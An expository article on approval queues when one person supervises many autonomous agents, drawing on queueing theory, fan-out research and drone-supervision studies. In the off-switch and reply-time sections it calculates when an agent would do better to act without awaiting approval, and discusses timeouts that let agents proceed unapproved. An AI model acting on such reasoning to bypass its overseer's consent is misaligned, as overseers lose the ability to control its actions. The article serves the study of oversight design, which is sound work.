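# Approval queues when one person supervises many autonomous agents

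## How approval requests queue up behind one person

An approval queue is the line that forms when several autonomous agents need permission from the same person, who can deal with only one of them at a time. The agents may be robots, drones or computer programs, and they are autonomous because they carry out a task of many steps without an instruction for each step. The person who answers them is the overseer, and an approval request is a question the overseer must answer before a given action goes ahead with human consent. Military engineers studied such queues long before AI programs reached offices. The mathematics is older still and comes from queueing theory, the branch of probability that grew out of planning telephone exchanges.

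Programmers now face such queues daily. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a programmer's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the program asks before it runs a command or changes a file. One programmer can start many sessions and leave them to work in the background. A single screen lists them under headings such as "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed", according to Anthropic's manual page for it, *agent view*. A counter shows how many sessions are waiting for the programmer, and a closer look at one shows a line such as "waiting 3m". If a session has only asked a question, the programmer can answer from the list and the session resumes, according to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*. To answer a permission prompt, the programmer has to open the session, which stays paused until then.

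The number of agents per person varies widely. Most of the developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of parallel work with coding agents, ran two to four sessions at once, typically to avoid sitting idle while a single agent worked. *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reports that an engineer on Amazon's Kiro team may have as many as 50 agents running, and quotes the team's head of engineering, Kathy Kam, on the need to plan the work so that each can run "with as little interruption as possible". But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (2026), the independent developer Groth describes a normal day in which one agent fixes a bug, another builds a feature, others work on the website and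 the marketing, and he is the bottleneck.

Agents also send the overseer questions that aren't approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classifies why Claude Code stopped on its own in a sample of half a million turns. In 35% of the stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. The difference matters little for the queue, since every kind of question takes up the same person's time.

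### Why an agent waits at all

An agent that stops to ask for approval loses time, so asking has to bring some benefit. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes that benefit in a model with one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of its value to the human, U. It can act at once, tell the human what it intends and wait for an answer, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero. A human who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is above zero and stop it when U is below zero.

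Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing damage worth 30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and giving up is worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the harmful case and permits the rest. The gain over the next best choice is 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human this gain is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the outcome could be either good or bad. They liken the result to a theorem of decision theory that free information never has a negative expected value, because the human's decision carries information about whether the action's value U is above or below zero.

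The proof depends on the quality of the human's judgement. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is confident about U may do better by acting than by asking someone who often errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain what the human wants. A programmer who knows the code is much closer to the ideal human than a toddler is, though perhaps less so late in the day. Anthropic's engineers observe that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

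A more serious gap here is that the model ignores time, so waiting for the human's answer carries no penalty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) comes close to this point when it notes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to ask every time and becomes too inefficient to be useful. A penalty for delay is easy to add. If each minute of waiting subtracts half a unit in the example above, a twelve-minute wait cancels the gain of 6. If answers take longer than that on average, the agent would do better to act at once, even counting the cases where acting causes harm.

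While its request is pending, the agent can keep waiting, act without approval, or drop the action. It waits no longer than its timeout, and an expiry rule determines what it does when the timeout arrives. Whether twelve minutes is a long time depends on how many other agents are asking the same person.

### Load, waiting time and reply time

Queueing theory splits the delay into two parts. Waiting time runs from when an agent sends a request until the overseer starts on it. Review time is how long the overseer then works on it. Their sum is the reply time, which is the agent's total delay.

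The arrival rate is the number of requests arriving per minute. The service rate is the number the overseer could answer per minute without pausing, or one divided by the average review time. The load is the arrival rate multiplied by the average review time. If 0.4 requests arrive per minute and each takes two minutes, the load is 0.8 and the overseer is busy four minutes out of five. At a load of 1, the overseer has no spare time, and if requests keep arriving at that rate, the queue grows without limit.

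In the simplest queue the requests arrive at random moments, independently of one another, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. DiVita, Morris and Osga (2005), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory*, applied this model to a naval operator who takes tasks from a list on a screen. Its mean reply time is

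mean reply time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

If reviews average two minutes, the service rate is 0.5 requests per minute. The mean reply time is 4 minutes when requests arrive at 0.25 per minute, 10 minutes at 0.4, 20 minutes at 0.45 and 40 minutes at 0.475. Going from 0.45 to 0.475 adds one request every 40 minutes and doubles the mean reply time.

A more general result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, drops the assumption about review times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use it for teams of people who check work that AI has drafted. For one overseer it reads

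mean waiting time = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time,

where ρ is the load and c² measures how uneven the reviews are: the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. It is 0 if every review takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution.

The steep rise comes from the factor ρ / (1 − ρ). Requests that arrive at random sometimes come in clumps, and the overseer can clear a clump only in time that would otherwise be idle. At a load of 0.8, a fifth of the overseer's time is spare; at 0.9, a tenth; and at 0.95, a twentieth. Each time the spare time halves, the average wait somewhat more than doubles. If review times are exponentially distributed with a mean of two minutes, the average wait rises from 8 minutes to 18 and then to 38.

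Uneven review times lengthen the wait even when the average review time stays the same. If an overseer needs one minute for nine requests out of ten and eleven minutes for the tenth, the average is two minutes and c² is 2.25. At a load of 0.8, the mean wait is then 13 minutes, compared with 4 if every review took exactly two minutes. The long case takes up eleven of every twenty minutes of reviewing, so a new request that finds the overseer busy will more often than not have arrived during a long review, and so will the requests that come in behind it.

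Both formulas assume that the overseer does nothing else. DiVita and colleagues thought this unrealistic for a naval operator, who turns to a tactical map when the list is empty and finishes looking at it before coming back. In their extended model, these absences are also exponentially distributed, and the mean wait rises by the average length of an absence, whatever the load. If a programmer turns to a job of her own whenever she finds the list clear, and these jobs last ten minutes on average, the average wait rises by ten minutes. If every job took exactly ten minutes, it would rise by only five, because a request that arrives during a job comes, on average, halfway through it. DiVita and colleagues compared a version of this model with the performance of an actual operator and judged its predictions effective. They also conceded that tasks arrived faster at some points of the exercise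 than at others, which the formulas do not account for.

A long wait for an approval can be as bad as no answer. In *SARC*, a design for building legal obligations into the running of AI agents, Besanson (2026) models requests for human decisions as a queue with one or more overseers. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson concludes that oversight is too slow to be effective if the mean wait exceeds the period in which an action can still be easily undone, however conscientious the overseer. Whoever decides which actions need approval also determines how fast requests arrive, so they cannot leave staffing to somebody else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, tracking the age of the queue and the approvals per hour, and slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents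 or adding reviewers when the load passes the limit.

### A waiting agent sends no new requests

The formulas so far describe an open queue, in which requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting. This describes a help desk with thousands of possible callers fairly well, but it is a poor fit for ten coding agents. If six agents are waiting for an answer, only four are working and can send a new request, so the arrival rate falls as the queue grows. The agents and the overseer form a closed loop, in which an agent works, asks, waits, gets its answer and goes back to work.

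Engineers know this arrangement as the machine repair queue, after a factory in which one repairman looks after a fixed number of machines. Each machine runs until it breaks down and then stands idle until the repairman has mended it. For machines read agents, for breakdowns requests and for repairs reviews. Let N be the number of agents, Z the average time an agent works before it asks, and S the average review time. If review times are exponential, the share of time in which the overseer has nothing to do is

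p₀ = 1 / Σ [ N! / (N − k)! × (S / Z)ᵏ ], summed over k from 0 to N,

and the mean reply time is

R = N × S / (1 − p₀) − Z.

The second line follows from counting requests in two ways. The overseer is busy for a share 1 − p₀ of the time, so they answer (1 − p₀) / S requests per minute. Each agent sends one request per loop, which takes Z + R minutes, so the N agents together send N / (Z + R) requests per minute. In the long run the two rates must be equal, and solving for R gives the formula.

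The answer can also be built up one agent at a time, which avoids the factorials. When one of N agents submits a request, the average number of requests ahead of it equals the average number, waiting or under review, in a system with only the other N − 1 agents. If that number is Q, the mean reply time is S × (1 + Q). For example, a single agent that works for 18 minutes and then needs a two-minute review gets its reply in 2 minutes, so it has a request under review a tenth of the time. If a second agent is added, each agent finds an average of 0.1 requests ahead of its own, and the mean reply time is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 minutes. Repeating the step gives the figures for any number of agents.

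### Eighteen minutes of work, two minutes of review

Suppose each agent works for an average of 18 minutes before it needs an answer, each review takes an average of 2 minutes, and both times are exponentially distributed.

| Agents | Overseer busy | Mean waiting time (min) | Mean reply time (min) | Share of time each agent works | Agents at work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 2.0 | 90% | 0.9 |
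| 5 | 48% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 83% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 10.6 | 12.6 | 59% | 8.8 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 20.0 | 22.0 | 45% | 9.0 |

With up to five agents, sharing an overseer adds very little delay. Delays start to grow faster at around ten agents, because a full round without any waiting takes 20 minutes and the overseer must supply two of them. From fifteen to twenty agents, the mean reply time grows by more than nine minutes, nearly two for each agent added, while the average number of agents at work barely changes. That average cannot exceed nine, because the overseer answers at most one request every two minutes and each answer starts 18 minutes of work. The ratio of 20 minutes to two is also the starting point for calculating fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once.

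In the open queue, where agents send a request every 18 minutes whether or not they have heard back about the last one, nine agents would bring the load to exactly 1 and the mean reply time would grow without limit. In the closed loop, nine agents wait only 5.2 minutes on average for a reply, because each agent stops work when it sends a request.

The example fits agents on long tasks better than it fits quick exchanges. An 18-minute stretch of work was unusual for Claude Code at the start of 2026. Anthropic put the median turn at about 45 seconds, although the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. The pattern of the results depends only on the ratio of work time to review time, so agents that work for nine minutes and need one minute of review would give the same table with every delay cut in half.

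The assumption of exponential review times is harder to defend. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the demands that coding agents place on computing systems, measured how long sessions waited for human input. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. In an exponential distribution with that median, one in ten would exceed 4.7 minutes. These waits cover every kind of input, and many of the long ones must come from people who were at lunch or asleep, so they are weak evidence about review time alone. Still, they suggest that an overseer's attention is a good deal more uneven than the table assumes, which would make real reply times in the middle rows longer. Uneven working stretches would not change the table's averages, which depend only on the mean length of those stretches.

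Production records also show agents idle for much of the time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding sessions. The median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime, less than even the agents in the bottom row of the table, and most of the pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. This doesn't prove that overseers were overloaded, because the pauses include waits for other agents and for follow-up instructions, and a session left open overnight will look idle even if no requests are queued.

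The example also simplifies by assuming that the overseer spends two minutes on each review, however long the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo derive that, for a reviewer who weighs the harm of delay, it becomes rational as congestion grows to let more drafts through unchecked and spend less effort on the rest. Shorter reviews would limit waiting times, but they would also give the agents less of the information they are waiting for.

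The agent from the off-switch example should ask for approval only if the average reply takes less than twelve minutes. In this queue, the mean reply time is 11.0 minutes with fourteen agents and 12.6 with fifteen, so the agent should ask in the smaller group but not in the larger one, even though its action is equally risky in both. A designer who considers only one agent might well add a timeout. Besanson's worked example has a ten-minute timeout for purchase orders of €50,000 or more, but with fifteen agents the average request would wait longer than that before the overseer looked at it.

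An agent that stops waiting ends its own delay, but the effect on the other agents is less obvious. If its request leaves the queue, everyone behind it moves up. But the agent also returns to work sooner and will soon have another question, which weakens the limit that waiting places on the queue's growth. If nobody removes the old request, the overseer may spend two minutes on an answer that no agent needs. What happens to the shared queue if every agent picks a timeout that suits it?

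## The view that team size follows from how long agents can be left alone

One view is that a designer can keep the queue too short to trigger timeouts by choosing the right number of agents in advance. The designer measures how long an agent can work unattended and how much of a person's time it then needs, and a simple division gives the largest team one person can supervise. Researchers at Brigham Young University developed this method for mobile robots from 2003 onwards. The later version requires measuring only one or two robots, so a designer can do it before paying for a fleet.

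### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) describes a robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. A user gives it a compass direction, and it drives that way until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Its effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target. The longer the user looks elsewhere, the more likely it is that the robot has stopped, so its average effectiveness falls. Neglect tolerance is how slowly it falls, and neglect time is how long it takes to reach the lowest level the designer considers acceptable.

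A coding agent that stops to ask for approval is much like the robot at the tree. It works at full speed and then stops, so its effectiveness declines gradually only when averaged over many stretches of work. The agents in the earlier example work for 18 minutes on average and then need a two-minute review. If their working times are exponentially distributed, 57% of them are still working ten minutes after their last answer, and 37% after 18 minutes. Average effectiveness falls to half its full level after 12.5 minutes, so that is the neglect time if a designer requires at least half. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a simpler measure, the average time until the robot stops making acceptable progress, which gives a neglect time of 18 minutes.

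Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the robot to bring it back to good performance. For an approval request, it is the review time. The two times together give the robot attention demand, which is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up:

robot attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

It is close to 1 for an ordinary car, because the driver can hardly look away. In the example it is 2/20, or 0.1. If one agent takes a tenth of the overseer's time, ten agents take all of it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

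fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

In the example, this gives 20/2 = 10. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reach the same formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* by counting how many reviews fit into the time one agent runs unattended. If that time is 18 minutes and each review takes two, the overseer can review nine other agents, for a team of ten.

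A designer can raise fan-out to 19 either by doubling the neglect time to 36 minutes or by halving the review to one minute. But the two times often rise and fall together. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and can then reason for itself for a long while. Writing the orders might take so much effort that the user ends up with less free time than before. Coding agents have a similar problem at review, because an agent that has worked for twice as long usually has more work to check. If its review also takes twice as long, fan-out stays at ten.

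In most workplaces, software agents don't yet run far on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. If each review took the same time, one person could supervise nearly a third more agents of the second kind. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much attention an agent needs.

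### Races with eighteen robots each

One way to measure fan-out directly is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving. This is realistic but slow, because every team size needs many trials. A quicker way is to give people more robots than they can use and count how many are active on average. Olsen and Wood used this method in *Fan-out* (2004) for a simulated search in which robots had to find and touch ten targets in an unexplored maze.

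They had first tried to measure neglect time by putting a robot down at a random spot with a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end ahead, and set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots with distant ones. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is

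fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

The two formulas agree if the robot keeps moving while the person attends to it, as a car does while the driver steers. An agent waiting for approval stands still during the review, so its activity time is 18 minutes and its fan-out is nine. The overseer can look after ten agents, including the one under review, which leaves nine at work. The closed loop of agents and overseer imposes the same ceiling of nine.

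The first test subjects were paid students, some of whom didn't try very hard. Olsen and Wood then held races with cash prizes for groups of eight, in which each person had 18 robots. The simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, the bouncing robots could get around small ones, and the planning robots worked out a path through everything within range of their sensors. The user interface was the same for all of them.

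| Robot type | Density of obstacles | Average fan-out | Average activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The last column is activity time divided by fan-out. Olsen and Wood use it as a relative measure of how much work each interaction takes, since nobody can time a person's thoughts directly. Each command starts one stretch of activity, so the ratio is also the average interval between commands. The results are good evidence for the central idea of the method. In both mazes the ratio did not differ significantly between robot types, while fan-out rose three- to fivefold. People gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they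 had, and the better robots got further on each command.

Two further competitions showed that interaction time isn't fixed. When a coarser display forced people to scroll around the maze, the effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%, and the fan-out of the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. Olsen and Wood also varied the robots' speed. The slowest bouncing robots needed attention least often, and people kept 4.4 of them going, compared with 1.6 of the fastest. But each interaction with the slow robots took nearly 40% more effort, which Olsen and Wood attributed to monitoring more robots and switching between them. A review that takes two minutes with a single coding agent may therefore take longer with a large team. If it took 40% longer, or 2.8 minutes, the fan-out in the example would drop from 10 to 7.4.

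The extra effort comes largely from having to recall what each robot was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the command. They suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. A list of agents that need input spares the overseer from having to choose one, but they warn that it may make the situation harder to understand if the person doesn't know why the software picked that robot.

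Extra robots also help only if there is work for them to do. In the early trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where they got in each other's way and fan-out was low, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge. Similarly, a programmer can make use of ten agents only if the work divides into ten parts that can be done at the same time.

### Predictions from one robot and a distraction

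Testing directly whether one person can handle eighteen robots would require building all eighteen. Crandall and colleagues instead estimated neglect and interaction times by repeatedly distracting people who had at most two robots. Forty students with no experience of the robots guided them through simulated mazes. Whenever a student finished with a robot, the program blocked access to it for a random period and set another task, either a second robot or two-digit arithmetic. Performance was how much closer the robot got to its goal, as a share of how much closer it could have got at top speed. The 120 ten-minute sessions produced one set of curves for how performance decayed during neglect and another for how it recovered under attention.

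The students steered the robot by joystick, told it what to do at the next junction, or laid out a series of waypoints. In moderately complex mazes, a robot with waypoints still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two kinds of control were at or near zero. The recovery curves started with a delay while the student worked out what the robot was doing. This delay is part of the interaction time, but timing only the commands would miss it.

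Some of the findings changed outside the simulator. Eight people who had driven the robot before repeated the test with a real one in a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. Performance still declined less under neglect with waypoints, but junction-by-junction commands now gave higher peak performance. The real robot's estimate of its position was imprecise, so it sometimes put waypoints in the wrong place. A designer therefore has to measure neglect time in conditions close to those of the actual job.

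Crandall and colleagues also extended the method to mixed teams. A team is feasible if the operator can leave each robot for long enough to attend to all the others. For every robot i,

neglect time of i ≥ sum of the interaction times of all the other robots.

With identical robots, this is the fan-out formula again. Suppose the overseer in the example takes on one unusual agent, which works for an hour and then needs a ten-minute review. The feasibility test allows five ordinary agents beside it. The overseer can leave an ordinary agent for 18 minutes, and if ten of those go to the long review, only four two-minute reviews of other agents will fit before returning to it. Adding up the agents' shares of the overseer's time would instead allow eight ordinary agents, because the unusual one takes up only a seventh of that time.

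Crandall and colleagues predict a team's performance by adding up the average performance that each robot can reach at given neglect and interaction times. They then search the feasible teams for the highest total. To test the predictions, they used data from 13 people to obtain the curves for two kinds of control: commands at each junction, and a more autonomous mode in which the robot explored a region by itself. Another 24 people then managed teams of three simulated robots, which had to collect nine goals. The study covered all four mixes of the two kinds of control, in mazes of three levels of complexity.

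The predicted completion times were close to the observed ones in the simplest mazes. In more complex mazes, teams made up mostly of junction-by-junction robots finished much sooner than predicted. The method assumes that robots are independent, but here any robot could collect any goal, so people posted robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby. The predicted ranking of the teams still almost matched the observed one. Nine to fifteen runs for each combination of team and maze are probably too few to support more than a ranking, which is also what a designer choosing between teams most needs to know.

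### Misjudging how long a robot can run

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested the two most common fan-out models against a new one in experiments and found that both older models overestimate how many robots a person can manage. The group, which includes Goodrich, traces the error to neglect time, which in the older models mixes the robot's ability with the person's behavior. The new model separates the time a robot can operate by itself from the time a person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and the actual figure falls further below that bound as the gap between ability and estimate grows.

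An error in either direction reduces the work done. Suppose an overseer has ten of the agents in the example. If she believes that they can run for only ten minutes and returns to each one that often, she has time for only (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 of them. If she believes that they can run for 30 minutes and doesn't check sooner, each agent works for 18 minutes out of every 32, so on average between five and six of the ten are at work.

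To study such effects, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson built a computer game based on an escape room (*A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed*, 2025). The player sends simulated robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. While dealing with a robot, the player estimates how long it will work independently. The game then hides the robot's actual movements and shows only a projected path and a countdown based on the estimate. The robot's speed and assigned task determine how long it can really keep going. Software logs how many robots are active each second. A later version has walls, traffic and robots that can queue several tasks.

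*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the new model's better accuracy in another setting with more uncertainty. Perkins's dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports that the model outperformed the older ones in three successive experiments.

This may apply only partly to approval requests. An agent that asks for approval alerts the overseer that it has stopped, so overestimating how long it can work alone does less harm, provided the overseer notices the request. Distrust remains a problem, because an overseer who keeps checking on agents that haven't asked for anything has less time for those that have. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson deliberately designed their game so that the player sets the strategy rather than just acting as a help desk when the automation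 gets stuck. Someone working through approval requests is closer to a help desk. The older formulas may be less wrong for that person than for the players, but none of these studies measured this.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The largest teams on record come from OFFSET, a program in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms of small ground and air vehicles in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that a single human can. They studied two commanders at the final exercise, in November 2021. A commander usually worked alone in a virtual reality headset, with no direct view of the vehicles. On the main days of the study, the swarm had 80 to 95 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

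Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Estimates ran from 0 to 100, and 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level. The longest continuous period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a windy day when the vehicles' communication network kept failing. Overload was more common during a demonstration for visitors, when the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to find their own way out, but this time the commander intervened early, which in fan-out terms means a shorter neglect time.

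The low overall figure deserves some caution. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload, which they expected to be a main part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of a different task, which can't show moments when there was too much to look at. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it for several hours every week. Other team members changed batteries and watched for safety hazards.

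The commander issued "tactics", such as surveying a building, instead of dealing with a hundred vehicles one by one. Software could choose suitable vehicles and send them there. The mission plan that opened the visitors' demonstration contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different swarm system at the same exercise, where the aim was for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

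In the fan-out formula, a group that follows one command counts as a single robot, so a commander with ten groups of ten has a fan-out of ten. Workload tended to rise when the commander picked out particular vehicles for a tactic, and an approval request also requires picking out a particular case. Perkins similarly found in the dissertation experiments that commands to groups made large teams possible but left the operator able to see and direct less of what each agent did. OFFSET is therefore strong evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but weak evidence that the same person could handle separate requests from a hundred agents.

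Ordinary practice involves far fewer robots per person than these exercises. Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, citing a 2005 assessment, put the ratio at one robot per person or fewer. *Teams*, part of an online survey of human–robot interaction, reports rescue robotics researcher Murphy's view that a search-and-rescue robot needs at least two operators, partly because somebody has to protect the people who operate it.

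### When two agents need attention at once

The main objection to the formula is that it works with averages. One overseer can handle ten agents without keeping any waiting only if their requests arrive two minutes apart, each just as the overseer finishes the last. Nine agents are then always at work. With the random times of the earlier example, an average of only 7.5 of the ten are at work. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, similarly object that the underlying model assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from robot to robot in sequence and false alarms never occur.

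Approval requests make the problem worse. A robot operator who sees that two robots' neglect times are about to run out together can attend to one of them early, but an overseer can't approve an action before the agent has proposed it. When two requests clash, one of the agents loses working time, even if the overseer was idle a minute earlier.

Defenders of the formula can reply that it was meant as a limit on team size, not as a forecast of waiting. Crandall and colleagues present fan-out as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently, and *Teams* calls it "only a designer guideline", too crude to decide from moment to moment when automation should take over. It works well as a bound in the example, because the average number of agents working stays below nine however many there are. A manager who plans to give one overseer thirty such agents can tell from a single division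 that most of them will be idle at any moment, and that shorter reviews or longer stretches of work would help more than adding agents.

The designer has to decide separately how far below the bound to stay, taking waiting time into account. The overseer in the example could take on seven agents and keep the average wait shorter than the two-minute review.

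## The view that waiting for the overseer sets the limit

The figure of seven agents assumes that the overseer sees every request as it arrives and goes straight from one to the next. Mary Cummings and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied operators of military drones, doubted that people work like this. In their view, the time drones spend waiting for an operator limits how many one person can supervise, and the operator's average workload is a poor guide to that limit. A drone that needs a new route may fly into enemy fire while it waits, even if its operator has been idle for half the mission.

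In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) identify three reasons a drone waits. First, it waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out what is wrong and sends a new command. Second, it may have to wait in a queue until the operator has finished with another drone, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. Third, the operator may lose situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The operator then doesn't realize that a drone needs help, so it waits even though the operator is free.

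An approval request waits while the overseer handles other requests, and also while the overseer is unaware of it. The queueing formulas cover only the first delay. DiVita and colleagues also allowed for an operator who looks away when the list is empty, but not for one who overlooks a request already on it.

### Fan-out with waiting included

The usual fan-out formula is equivalent to dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the interaction time:

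fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Ten agents in the example wait four minutes on average, so their corrected fan-out is 18/(2 + 4) + 1 = 4 instead of 10. But a team of four would wait much less than four minutes, so this figure is too low. Since waiting time depends on team size, a designer has to try several sizes to find the largest one that doesn't exceed the fan-out calculated from its own waiting time. Six agents wait 1.4 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 6.2, but seven wait 1.9 minutes, which gives only 5.6. The corrected limit is therefore six.

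A seventh agent would still be useful. It raises the average number of agents at work from 5.0 to 5.7, and ten agents raise it to 7.5. The formula is so strict because it counts some minutes twice. While one agent waits in the queue, the overseer is reviewing another agent's request, and the formula counts those minutes as both review and waiting. It doesn't double-count the minutes in which a free overseer fails to notice a request, and those minutes are lost.

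Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not a forecast. Caution is justified for armed drones. For coding agents, six is better understood as the largest team that still gets quick replies, because larger teams still get more work done.

### Twelve people with four drones each

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervises four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. The drones follow their planned routes on their own. The operator arms and fires the weapons and changes the plan when something unexpected happens. Twelve people took part, nine of them serving officers or members of an officer training program. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen.

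Each person used one of four versions of the software. The manual version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the passive version turned it into a color-coded timeline. The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested ways to avoid them. The "superactive" version used management by exception, in which software announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless a person objects. The operator had 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing.

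| Source of the wait | What the software timed | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Queue | A drone's wait while the operator dealt with another and then turned directly to it | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Loss of situation awareness | A drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 | 239.7 |

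Unnoticed problems caused more than twice as much waiting as the other two sources combined. They accounted for 63% of waiting in the sessions with seven changes of plan and 72% in those with thirteen. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into their formula, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version of the software. The smallest fall came with management by exception, in which operators didn't have to approve each shot. The queue should have mattered less in this version, but a drone whose route had become dangerous still had to wait until somebody noticed. In the example, an average wait of 80 seconds would lower fan-out by 36%, from 10 to 6.4.

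The active version had the largest fall, although it was meant to prevent overload. Its users became absorbed in removing every predicted bottleneck from the schedule and lost track of the drones. Long queues then formed late in the sessions, when several difficult changes of plan came up together. A tool that warns a programmer about a coming rush of approval requests could backfire in the same way if acting on the warnings takes time away from handling the requests.

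*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier and longer report on the experiment, found that management by exception gave the best results on several measures but also led to drones mistakenly destroying more friendly targets. The report concludes that waits due to lost awareness are hard to eliminate, so there must be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

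The experiment is better evidence that such waits exist than of how much they reduce capacity. Only three people used each version, and the waits varied enormously. Everyone had four drones, so the 36% is a fall in calculated capacity, and the experiment didn't test how many drones these operators could manage. The software also inferred what people were doing from mouse clicks and time stamps. Someone who thought about a drone's problem before selecting it would have looked unaware of it, so part of the 264 seconds may have been interaction time rather than waiting. An approval request on a list should also be easier to notice than a drone on a dangerous course, at least for an overseer who looks at the list.

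### Simulating the operator

Cummings's group also used discrete event simulation, because average waits don't show what happens when three vehicles need help within the same minute. In this kind of simulation, a program tracks every vehicle and the operator through a mission, one event at a time. In the drone experiment, demand for the operator's attention could arise when a vehicle reached its target and needed arming, when a threat appeared on its route, or when the operator decided to revise a schedule that was still working.

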